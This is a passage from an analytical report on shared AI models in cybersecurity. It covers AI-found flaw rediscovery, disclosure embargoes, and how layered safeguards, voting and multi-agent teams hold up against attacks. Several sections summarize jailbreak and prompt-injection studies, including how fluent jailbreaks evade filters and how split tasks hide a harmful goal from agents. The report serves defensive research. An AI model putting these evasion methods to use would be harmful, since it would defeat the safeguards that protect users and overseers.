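Attackers therefore face a trade-off. Hosted models such as Astra can resist traps better, but their providers can ban the attacker. Open-weight models avoid that risk but may be easier to trap. GPT-5.6 Cyber is an exception, since it is also hosted but failed in all ten of its runs with the combined deceptions. The trade-off may not last, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only several months in cyber ability, and their resistance to deception may improve as that ability does.

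### Striking back

Some defenses reach outside the defender's own network. Mantis's active mode gives the defender control of the attacker's computer. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also showed how to make an agent run untrusted code, which could give the defender access to the attacker's systems. Such access could reveal who is behind an attack, and the attacker's files might identify the model more reliably than writing style does.

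Computer crime laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally prohibit accessing someone else's computer without permission, even in response to an attack. A defender might argue that the attacker's own agent opened the connection, but the agent's operator did not give permission for access. Pasquini and colleagues kept their Mantis experiments on isolated machines and acknowledged the legal and ethical difficulties. They describe such methods as a possible form of "hack-back" and consider them unsuitable for general use.

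The computer running the agent may also belong to someone other than the attacker. The hacker whom Unit 42 investigated could run commands on 11 servers belonging to other people, and a defender who struck back at an agent launched from one of them would be breaking into a victim's machine. The agent could also belong to a security tester with permission to examine the network. A decoy that delays the tester's agent does little harm, but a counterattack could damage the tester's computer or expose other clients' data.

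## Whether the same models find the same software flaws

When attackers and defenders search ordinary software with AI models, they may find the same flaws. If they do, a defender who searches first can leave little for later attackers to find, but others are also more likely to discover flaws that someone is keeping secret. That matters to a spy agency that saves flaws for its own operations, and to a software maker that needs a few weeks of secrecy to prepare a patch. If models find different flaws, secrets last longer, but a defender's search gives less protection.

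### Rediscovery before AI

Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery by people and simpler tools. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined about 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, which a private research group had collected over 14 years. All of them used zero-days, flaws with no public patch. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent of the flaws in the group's stock. The share was under 1 percent in a typical 90-day period and 40 percent over the full 14 years.

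Herr, Schneier and Morris found higher rates in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all serious, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7 percent of the flaws had been reported independently by at least two parties. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android, but only 2 of 57 flaws for OpenSSL.

The studies differ partly because they counted different things. Ablon and Bogart's group chose flaws that were useful for attacks, and the study checked whether the public later found them. Herr and colleagues counted every case in which two parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker, even if both had used the same fuzzer, a program that feeds junk data to software to make it crash. They reasoned that attackers are more likely to rediscover a flaw if a widely available tool can find it. Ablon and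 Bogart similarly warned that researchers who use the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones.

The gap also depends on how the risk is calculated. Ablon and Bogart estimate that the average exploit lasts 6.9 years before its flaw becomes public, assuming a constant risk of disclosure. That implies a yearly risk of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5 percent, which is close to Herr and colleagues' overall rate. The 5.7 percent figure is a median over one-year periods, so a few years with many disclosures hardly affect it. The lifetime estimate uses only the 127 exploits with good enough dates.

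Both studies have gaps. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only until a patch came out, because nobody gains much by reporting a flaw that already has a fix. They also left out most minor flaws, which people seem to rediscover more often. At Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs for bug reports, the rediscovery rate was 16.9 percent for the most severe flaws and 28.1 percent for the next level down. Neither study measured how often two rival groups secretly hold the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that Ablon and Bogart's question didn't quite match the one critics of government secrecy cared about most.

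### Duplicate reports in 2026

When a researcher reports a flaw privately, the people who know about it usually agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while developers prepare a fix. In spring 2026, maintainers of open-source software began to doubt that embargoes still worked. On April 29, Lang (2026) reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, that independent groups using language models were sending Red Hat the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel developer, replied the next day that the kernel team was getting duplicate reports from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

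Three weeks later, Bagnall (2026) estimated in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. Each invalid report seemed to be wrong in a different way. If that is generally true, a second report of the same bug is good evidence that the bug is real.

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained in May of "enormous duplication" by people who find the same things with the same tools. Several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day, according to new kernel documentation that Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes. Kernel developers have begun to handle such bugs in public, as Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* explains.

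One participant, ROI AI (2026), which posted from a company sales address, disagreed and said it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicate. If a third of bugs are each reported twice, a quarter of all reports are duplicates, and the chance that 12 reports would include none is only about 3 percent. This is counterevidence if the project had checked the reports, but the word "yet" leaves open whether it had. ROI AI added that any duplicates would help maintainers decide what to fix first.

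Samba's figure of one third is a rough estimate by one developer. It is well above Herr and colleagues' 12.7 percent, but not far above Bugcrowd's rate for less severe flaws. More importantly, duplicates can increase because more people are searching, even if their models have nothing in common. Lang, Greg KH and Bagnall don't say which models the reporters used, so their experience shows that rediscovery is common, but not that shared models cause it.

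### Reproducing the Mythos findings

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its main example was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an outsider take control of a machine. Others soon tried to find the same flaw with older or smaller models. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI-based flaw detection, gave eight models only the faulty function and some context. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that all eight spotted the problem. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder, and only one of the eight worked it out completely.

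A model that reports a flaw in any code will also report a famous one, so Fort gave six of the models the repaired function, three times each. Three reported a flaw every time, and only one was right every time. The results were better when Fort put models in a simple scanner that read a whole file and checked its own findings several times. *System Over Model* reports that six models, three of them not among the original eight, found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired code in 1 of 18.

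The results varied from run to run. One of the six models found the flaw in only one run of three, and three others found it in two. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the same scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw until a second run.

Models also did worse when they had more code to read. The security company Semgrep gave models whole files containing flaws Mythos had found, and the best open model, a version of Qwen 3.6, picked out the right function in one of eight attempts. Given only the function, it matched the best models in six of eight, according to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cites these results to argue against people who concluded from Fort's first test that anyone could point a cheap model at a large program and find the same flaws as Mythos.

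Other replications used stronger models. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, each model found a flaw in how the cryptography library Botan checks certificates in all three of its runs, but both misread the relevant rule in another library, wolfSSL. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a harness that reproduced Mythos findings with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1, and also found new flaws.

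The people who ran these replications knew what they were looking for, which attackers and defenders normally don't. The tests show that many models can recognize some of the flaws Mythos found, but two searchers' chances of finding the same flaw also depend on whether their harnesses lead them to the same file.

### Searches that found different flaws

In November 2026 the security vendor Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects with the same harness. Removing repeats and false alarms reduced their 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one of these issues appeared in all three models' findings, 20 appeared in two models' findings, and the other 100 appeared in only one model's findings.

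Echo concludes that a defender who relies on one model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. It also stresses how much checking and fixing remains after a search, a message that serves its business. Some of the 121 issues may not be real flaws, and if models rarely make the same false report, as happened at Samba, those issues would make the overlap look smaller than it is. The models also assessed the same issues differently. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol considered it documented behavior. It was rated low after testing.

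SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* also found that four models caught different types of flaws and together found many more than any one of them. But Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that a single model can also produce quite different lists of flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could choose where to look, built their own tools and reviewed one another's findings. For comparison, other Mythos Preview agents worked alone on sections of the code that Anthropic assigned to them.

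The cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with 12 in common. Whether that is surprisingly little overlap, as PentesterLab (2026) called it, depends on which search a defender had run before an attacker ran the other. The larger search would have given the defender 57 percent of the flaws in the smaller one, but the smaller search would have given less than 5 percent of the flaws in the larger one. The cooperating agents also used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core code, the only code the independent agents were allowed to search.

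### Why both results can be true

Suppose that one run of a model finds a particular flaw with probability *q*, and that runs are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* runs finds it is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If *q* is 5 percent, a second run will find only 5 percent of the flaws that the first run found, so two researchers who compare lists will see almost no overlap. But a hundred runs together have a 99.4 percent chance of finding any given flaw. Echo compared three models, while the Linux developers hear from everyone who searches Linux and reports the results. At 5 percent per run, eight other searches give a flaw about a one in three chance of a duplicate report, which is Samba's rate.

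Echo's counts are almost exactly what independent searches would produce if the three projects contained 296 flaws and each model had a 16.1 percent chance of finding any given flaw.

| Issues found by | Echo's count | Expected from independent searches |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | 101 |
| Two models | 20 | 19 |
| All three models | 1 | 1 |

The two assumed values were chosen to fit the counts, so the match is weak evidence that the models search independently. Mythos also found more flaws than the other two models, but the calculation treats all three alike. Still, the calculation shows that the overlap can be small even if the models have the same blind spots. Three runs of one model could produce the same table if each run found a random sample of the flaws.

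Researchers need to run each model several times to tell these explanations apart. If repeated runs keep finding new flaws, chance explains much of the difference between lists, but if they find the same flaws each time, the models have lasting blind spots. PentesterLab reports that the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws, and that most models found substantially more of the flaws when their three runs were combined. Chance therefore plays a large part, at least within three runs.

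An average success rate doesn't show whether separate runs of the same model find the same flaws. In a test of flaws that let one user reach another's data, Mythos found 13.9 percent and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2 percent, according to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. Ten runs of Mythos would together find 78 percent of the flaws if each run had an independent 13.9 percent chance of finding each flaw, but only 13.9 percent if every run found the same ones.

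Real runs probably fall somewhere in between, because agents that share a model, a prompt and a harness tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Agents that search for flaws may likewise start in the same places. If so, they will quickly produce duplicate reports of the flaws there, but could miss others even after hundreds of runs.

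### Estimating how many flaws remain

Overlap between two searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws a program contains. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If the first search finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

If two searches are independent, the second should find the same share of the first's flaws as of all flaws, so *m*/*n*₁ should equal *n*₂/*N*. For example, if each search finds 60 flaws and 12 are found by both, the second search found a fifth of the first's flaws. Its 60 flaws are then probably a fifth of all flaws, which makes the total 300.

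The estimate is too low if the same flaws are easier for both searches to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, which each search finds half the time, and 200 hard ones, which each finds 5 percent of the time. Each search then finds 60 flaws on average, as before, but they have about 25.5 in common. The formula gives 141 flaws when there are 300. Similar models are likely to make this error larger. A defender whose repeated searches turn up the same flaws may therefore wrongly conclude that few remain. If the searches look in different places, they overlap less and the estimate is too high.

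In Anthropic's experiment, the formula makes most sense for the core code, which both groups of agents searched. If half of the cooperating agents' 266 flaws were there, the estimate is 21 × 133/12, or about 233 flaws. The two groups together found 142, which would leave about 90 undiscovered. With only 12 flaws in common, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 390. Because both groups ran on the same model, the true number is more likely to be above the estimate, unless their different search methods reduced the overlap.

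### Embargoes and the advantage of searching first

Lang concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. The arithmetic supports shortening embargoes more clearly than abandoning them. Suppose one independent search takes place each day, with a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw. The chance that someone rediscovers it is about 50 percent within two weeks and 99 percent within 90 days. But most of the people searching may be researchers who will report it. If one search in ten is by an attacker, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is about 7 percent within two weeks and 37 percent within 90 days.

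Ending the embargo early reveals the flaw to every attacker at once. Bagnall said that language models also make it easier to turn a patch or announcement into an exploit, so it is more important that everyone patches at the same time. The right length for an embargo may therefore depend on how the software reaches its users. At Bagnall's workplace, some programs on workstations update automatically, while engineers seem to spend all their time planning upgrades of the cloud system OpenStack.

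Searching first helps defenders most when they search a lot. Suppose a program has 300 flaws, and each run has a 5 percent chance of finding each one. One run by an attacker would find 15 on average. If the defender had already made 20 runs and fixed every flaw found, the attacker would find about five. After 100 runs by the defender, the attacker would usually find none. Searching first helps less if the attacker's model can find flaws that the defender's never does, or if the defender doesn't fix the flaws in time.

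Fixing flaws is slower than finding them. As of May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports, but only 97 fixes had been made, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. About 91 percent of the 1,900 candidates reviewed by outside firms were real. In June, 21 organizations reported about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

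The head start that restricted access gives defenders can be short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to selected partners on April 7. By May 13, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) had cited a UK AI Security Institute evaluation that found GPT-5.5, a generally available model, comparable to Mythos. Defenders who had found a flaw with Mythos but not yet fixed it then had to assume that anyone with access to GPT-5.5 might find it too.

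Attackers who want to save a flaw for later face the same problem. A flaw found with a popular model and an ordinary prompt may stay secret for far less than the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart estimated. An attacker could reduce the chance that others find it by using an unusual model or harness, or by searching code that few others examine.

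## What using several models gains and costs

The fourth premise of the monoculture argument is that whoever exploits a shared weakness gains more than the other side can recover. Using several different models is the obvious remedy, and whether it helps depends on how a system combines them.

### How the arrangement changes the arithmetic

Suppose three different models each fail against 5 percent of attacks, and their failures are independent. In a stack of filters, any one filter can block an attack, so the attacker has to beat all three, which happens 0.05³ of the time, or 0.0125 percent. In a team of agents that act on one another's messages without checking them, the attacker has to beat only one agent, which happens 1 − 0.95³ of the time, or 14.3 percent. With three copies of one model that always fail together, 5 percent of attacks would succeed in both cases, so using different models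 makes successful attacks 400 times rarer in the stack but almost three times more common in the team.

| Arrangement | The attacker must beat | Three independent models | Three identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of filters | All three | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Majority vote | Two of three | 0.7% | 5% |
| Team that trusts its members | Any one | 14.3% | 5% |

A fleet of separate agents, such as one at each of three companies, doesn't fit in a single row. On average the attacker compromises 5 percent of the agents, whether or not they run on the same model. With different models, the attacker has a 14.3 percent chance of compromising at least one agent and a 0.0125 percent chance of compromising all three. A mixed fleet is therefore worse if the attacker needs only one foothold in a network the agents share, and better if the danger is all the agents stopping at once.

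Adding filters to a stack reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless inputs, three independent filters together block almost 6 percent. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that, of the seven best open-weight spam detectors it tested, the most sensitive missed 9.4 percent of spam, while another flagged 13 percent of legitimate messages. A combined filter that blocked every message flagged by any of the seven would miss at most 9.4 percent of spam but block at least 13 percent of legitimate messages.

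### Filters in layers

Real filters don't fail independently, and adding one can change how the others behave. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected open-weight model from 2023. These included a guard model that checks both prompts and answers, a filter for improbable text, two detectors that read Vicuna's internal state, and a system prompt that encourages refusal. The attacker knew each defense and evolved fluent jailbreaks against it for 100 harmful requests.

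| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all of the security. Adding six layers to it made no measurable difference to security and more than tripled the refusals of harmless prompts. The full stack refused 23 of the 100 harmless prompts that no single layer had refused, because some layers changed the input to the next ones. It also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless prompts.

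Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of the weaker safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member. All six weaker layers together did better than the best of them alone, which let through 65 percent of requests. But only 47 percent of requests got past every layer when the layers were tested separately, so combining the six achieved less than half of the predicted improvement.

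This evidence is about different mechanisms around one small model, not about several modern base models. It also supports keeping layers that look useless, because a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't tell which layer will matter. The filter for improbable text blocked none of the fluent jailbreaks but every prompt that carried a fixed, meaningless suffix. The guard model let through 19 percent instead of 3 percent when a second attacker, with a thirtieth of the search budget, used a model to rewrite its own prompts.

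### Agents that work together

Teams of agents are often easier to attack than single agents, even when every member runs on the same model. In one test in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), an attack succeeded 58 percent of the time against a team running on Claude 4.6 and 6 percent of the time against a single agent. If the team were more vulnerable only because it gave the attacker more chances, it would need about 14 independent agents to reach 58 percent. A more likely explanation is that each agent saw too little of the task to recognize the attack.

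*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) supports that explanation. Attacks on some teams of agents succeeded up to 3.8 times as often as attacks on a single agent, although those teams did better at harmless tasks. Agents that could see the whole harmful goal could each refuse it, while agents in a chain received processed pieces that hid the goal. No layout was always safest. Teams with a central coordinator were the riskiest on one benchmark and the safest kind of team on two others.

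The risk of compromise also depends on how many agents must propose an action before the system carries it out. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied a system whose agents can run commands on the host computer, using GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick. A single agent was compromised in 24 percent of trials. When the system carried out any action proposed by at least one of seven agents, the compromise rate was 86 percent, the rate expected from seven independent agents. When at least half of the agents had to agree, the rate was 48 percent.

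The 48 percent figure can't be right if each agent still failed 24 percent of the time. Seven agents would then average 1.68 failures per trial, and a majority requires four, so a majority could fail in at most 42 percent of trials. Perhaps the agents failed more often in the second experiment. At a 24 percent failure rate, a majority of independent agents would fail in only about 6 percent of trials. Requiring agreement must be safer than letting any agent act, but these numbers don't show by how much.

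A vote also fails if the attacker controls enough voters or can fool them all in the same way. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) let attackers control some of the agents that send answers to a manager. The attacks succeeded up to 100 percent of the time against existing ways of combining the answers. The paper's replacement picks the answer closest in meaning to a large enough group of the others. It assumes that most agents are honest and will roughly agree. A prompt injection that fools most of the honest agents would break that assumption, because the wrong answer would then have the most support.

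Committees of different models can still be useful. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when such committees judged other models' work, the members' errors remained different enough for voting to help against prompt injection. In *Distilling LLM Ensemble Annotations for Weakly Supervised Malware Classification Using QLoRA* (2026), a simple majority vote among several models sorted malware into families better than the best single model. Neither result shows how a committee would perform against an input designed to beat all of it.

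Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, are more pessimistic about mixing models. They had one agent write code for 280 security-relevant tasks while four others reviewed it over five rounds. The teams reduced security flaws by up to half overall. But among the programs the reviewers approved, certain flaws became more common from round to round, such as code that lets an attacker redirect users to another website. Teams with different base models amplified many of the same flaws. The researchers also combined three models in all six possible ways, and these mixed teams still amplified particular flaws.

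In a second experiment, Ganesh and colleagues told one agent on a hiring panel to favor certain ethnic groups for two rounds, then removed the instruction. The other agents had picked up the bias and kept it. The bias also spread through panels whose members ran on different models. An attacker who briefly controls one agent on a security team might similarly keep influencing the team after losing control of that agent.

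### When one success is enough

Diversity has a clearer benefit when the defender needs only one model to succeed. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system that uses five agents to repair software flaws. The agents differ in design and use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent had five attempts on a set of 92 flaws that experts had planted in real open-source programs.

| Agent | Flaws repaired, out of 92 |
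|---|---|
| Claudelike | 72 |
| Martian | 76 |
| Vincent | 83 |
| Prism | 84 |
| MultiRetrieval | 84 |
| Any of the five | 87 |

The five agents together repaired three more flaws than the best single agent, but they used 25 attempts per flaw instead of five. One agent with more attempts would probably not have repaired as many flaws, since four of the five agents repaired no additional flaws on their fifth attempt. The agents also differ in their harnesses, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using different base models.

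*PatchIsland* saves money by starting with the agents that usually do best and calling others only if they fail. The first choice produced 91 percent of the successful repairs. This works because the system can run tests to see whether a repair has failed. A malware scanner can't save money this way, because when a model misses an attack, the scanner has no sign that it should try another. It has to run every model on every file, which adds delay and memory use, according to *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025).

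A bad patch can also pass the tests. In the competition it was built for, the system produced 14 patches for flaws the organizers had not planted, and 10 of those patches passed the available checks but were wrong. Adding agents increases the chance that one of them will produce a wrong patch that passes.

### What a shared dataset or base model rules out

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study when models trained separately on the same data can avoid failing together, for example malware detectors that several companies train on the same files. They prove one negative and one positive result.

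The negative result is that no training method can make up for missing information. If a type of malware accounts for one in 10,000 files, a random collection of 10,000 files has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it. Every detector trained on that collection may then miss the type, however many detectors there are. Reducing the chance of such a gap to 1 percent takes about 46,000 files, and 0.01 percent takes about 92,000. In general, the amount of data must grow with the logarithm of 1/*γ*, where *γ* is the acceptable chance of joint failure. A detector could catch the missing type by flagging everything unfamiliar, but it would raise too many false alarms to meet the theorem's requirement that each model be accurate.

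The positive result concerns errors that come from the random choices a program makes during training, such as its starting point. Suppose that, with those choices held fixed, the program would classify a given file the same way after training on almost any sample of data. Let *ρ* be the largest allowed chance that two samples lead to different answers, and let *q* be the chance that one trained model gets the file wrong, which must be below one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of possible datasets, *k* models trained on the same data with fresh random choices all fail with probability at most

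(2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*.

If *q* is 5 percent and *ρ* is 1 percent, the bound for three models is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, and it holds for at least 90 percent of datasets. That is lower than 5 percent but much higher than the 0.0125 percent that independent models would achieve. Methods this stable need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues recommend giving each model its own part of the data instead, unless there are so many models that *k* approaches 1/*ρ*², which is 10,000 here.

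A shared base model adds another source of joint failure. Suppose 5 percent of possible base models have a blind spot that makes every derivative miss a certain attack, and the rest have none. Three derivatives of separately chosen bases all miss the attack 0.0125 percent of the time, while three derivatives of one base all miss it 5 percent of the time. If instead derivatives of half the possible bases miss the attack 9 percent of the time and derivatives of the other half miss it 1 percent of the time, sharing a base only raises the chance that all three miss it from 0.0125 to about 0.037 percent. The harm from sharing a base depends on how much bases differ in their weaknesses. Repeating the fine-tuning generally can't remove a blind spot that comes from the base.

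The proofs cover models that sort inputs into two classes and are trained on random samples of correctly labeled data. The negative result describes a worst case, so it doesn't apply to every dataset. The positive result also applies only to an input chosen before training. An attacker studies the trained models first and then chooses an input that they misclassify, so the bound doesn't limit what a determined attacker could find.

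### One well-defended model or several

The arithmetic so far assumes equally robust models, but actual models differ a lot. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attack success rate was 0.5 percent for the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5 percent for the least robust, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that divided its agents evenly between the two would face an average rate of 4.5 percent, nine times the rate for Opus alone. Attacks that had beaten Opus often worked on other models too, so the second model might well fail when Opus did.

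Voting doesn't always solve this. Suppose the best model fails 1 percent of the time and two others fail 5 percent of the time, all independently. A majority vote then fails about 0.3 percent of the time, which beats the best model alone. If the two others fail 15 percent of the time, the vote fails 2.5 percent of the time, and the company would do better to use the best model alone.

Schneier argued that experts can secure one operating system better than several, and the same argument supports relying on one model. It is strongest for agents that trust one another and for companies that can afford only one security team. But it assumes that the best model stays the best and that its users keep access to it. The guard model's uneven results against two attackers show how uncertain it can be which model is best. Using several models is worth more to someone who could survive losing half of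 their systems but not all, such as a power grid operator. A second filter from another model family can also make sense if its false alarms are tolerable, because an attacker who has beaten the first filter may still have to beat the second.

### Speed of switching and repair

An attacker whose harness supports several models can switch between them by changing a setting. The hacker Unit 42 investigated had this ability. The published cases don't show how quickly attackers switch models after a trap stops them.

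Defenders vary more in how quickly they can switch models. DoorDash's estimates for replacing its Chinese models ranged from almost no time to six months, and security products may need more testing than ordinary business software. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, filters that read only the prompt worked equally well when a Llama model replaced Vicuna, but one detector that reads the model's internal state went from blocking none of the fluent jailbreaks to blocking 49 percent after it was retrained for the new model. The detector could just as easily have got worse, so a company that switches models has to test its defenses again.

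depthfirst's *Why Defenders Can’t Bet on One Model* argues that security products should be able to change models because a provider may restrict access or alter a model's behavior. The company sells a product that sends each task to whichever model does it best. Its argument is reasonable, but it offers no measurement of how long a switch takes or what it does to detection rates.

A hosted model has a different advantage because its provider can repair it for everyone. As an illustration, suppose 1,000 customers share a weakness and the provider fixes it after three days, for a total exposure of 3,000 customer-days. Now suppose 1,000 owners run their own copies of an open-weight model, and every 60 days half of those still exposed replace theirs. The average owner is then exposed for about 87 days, for a total of about 87,000 owner-days. But a hosted model can break for everyone at once,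 as CrowdStrike's sensor did.

The claim that old open-weight copies stay vulnerable is mostly inference. Developers can't change files that people have already downloaded, and Tan and colleagues found that further training weakened inherited jailbreaks only slightly. But an owner can add a filter without changing the model, and nobody seems to have measured how long vulnerable copies stay in use.

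### Whether randomization can help

For a language model, the closest equivalent to randomizing memory layout is to vary something attacks depend on but ordinary users don't.

The randomness models already have is not enough to prevent recurring kinds of flaws. When Ganesh and colleagues repeated their experiments ten times with different random choices, the programs and scores varied, but the same kinds of flaws kept growing.

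Altering the input works against some attacks. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards makes several copies of a prompt, changes 10 percent of the characters in each, and takes a vote on the answers. It cut the success rate of the fixed suffix from 32 to 5 percent, but that of fluent jailbreaks only from 74 to 65 percent. A suffix, like a buffer overflow, depends on exact details, while a fluent jailbreak works through its meaning, which the changes have to preserve so that the model can still answer ordinary requests. The safeguard also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 8 to 20 percent.

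A company could instead choose a model at random for each request. If an attacker has an input that works against only one of three models, a single attempt succeeds a third of the time, but at least one of five attempts succeeds 87 percent of the time. Secretly assigning each customer one model avoids this, because repeating the attack doesn't help against customers who have the other two. But the attacker then needs only three inputs to reach everyone. Because only a few good base models exist, choosing among them provides much less variety than randomizing memory layouts, which can vary in a huge number of ways.

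The most promising candidate is secretly rearranging a base model's weights before fine-tuning. This sharply reduced attacks inherited from the base model for half of the small models Tan and colleagues tested. Each owner could have a different arrangement, with little downside for users. It is still unknown whether the method works on large models, or against attackers who know about it and can query the finished product.

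### Insurance, disclosure and joint testing

Some costs of monoculture fall on parties other than the company that chooses the model, such as its insurer. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the businesses depend on one model and fail together, the average is still 10 a year, but all 1,000 claims arrive in the same year, about once a century. An insurer that can pay 50 claims a year could cover the independent claims, but the shared failure would bankrupt it.

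If the businesses were divided evenly among ten independent models, a bad year would usually bring 100 claims instead of 1,000. Bad years would be more common, with at least one model failing in almost 10 percent of years. No individual business would be safer, but the insurer would need much smaller reserves. Li, Sarna and Lin's work on correlated models shows that insurers are already studying the problem. An insurer could charge a new customer more for using a model that many of its customers already use, which would give buyers a reason to consider a risk they otherwise ignore.

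To do this, the insurer would have to know which base model each product uses. The "AI bill of materials" that the House chairmen proposed would help, and Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* also urges organizations to look into where their models come from. But publishing this information shows attackers which base model to study. Wang and colleagues point out that public disclosure can reveal both a system's model and its rule for combining answers. Confidential disclosure to customers, insurers and regulators would provide most of the benefit with less of that risk.

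Disclosure alone wouldn't show whether two products fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor names weak evidence of independence and recommends measuring how strongly failures correlate, and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. Gradient Institute adds that unanimity in an unclear case should prompt a closer look, and suggests including human reviewers or rule-based checks that don't share the models' training.

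Alotaibi and Ahmed show how easily a joint test can mislead. When they sent the same 800 jailbreaks to every safeguard, two of them had a perfect correlation of 1. This looked like a serious shared weakness, but neither safeguard had blocked a single prompt, so both simply passed on Vicuna's answers. Testing the unprotected model on the same inputs revealed the mistake. They also distinguish three questions that testers tend to confuse:

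- whether an attacker who redesigns the attack for each defense can obtain the same harmful answers from all of them
- whether two defenses fail on the same input
- whether an attacker can beat the complete system

A regulator worried about one jailbreak spreading across an industry needs the answer to the second question. A company deciding whether to buy another filter needs the answer to the third. It can get that answer only by attacking the assembled product and testing how it handles harmless requests.
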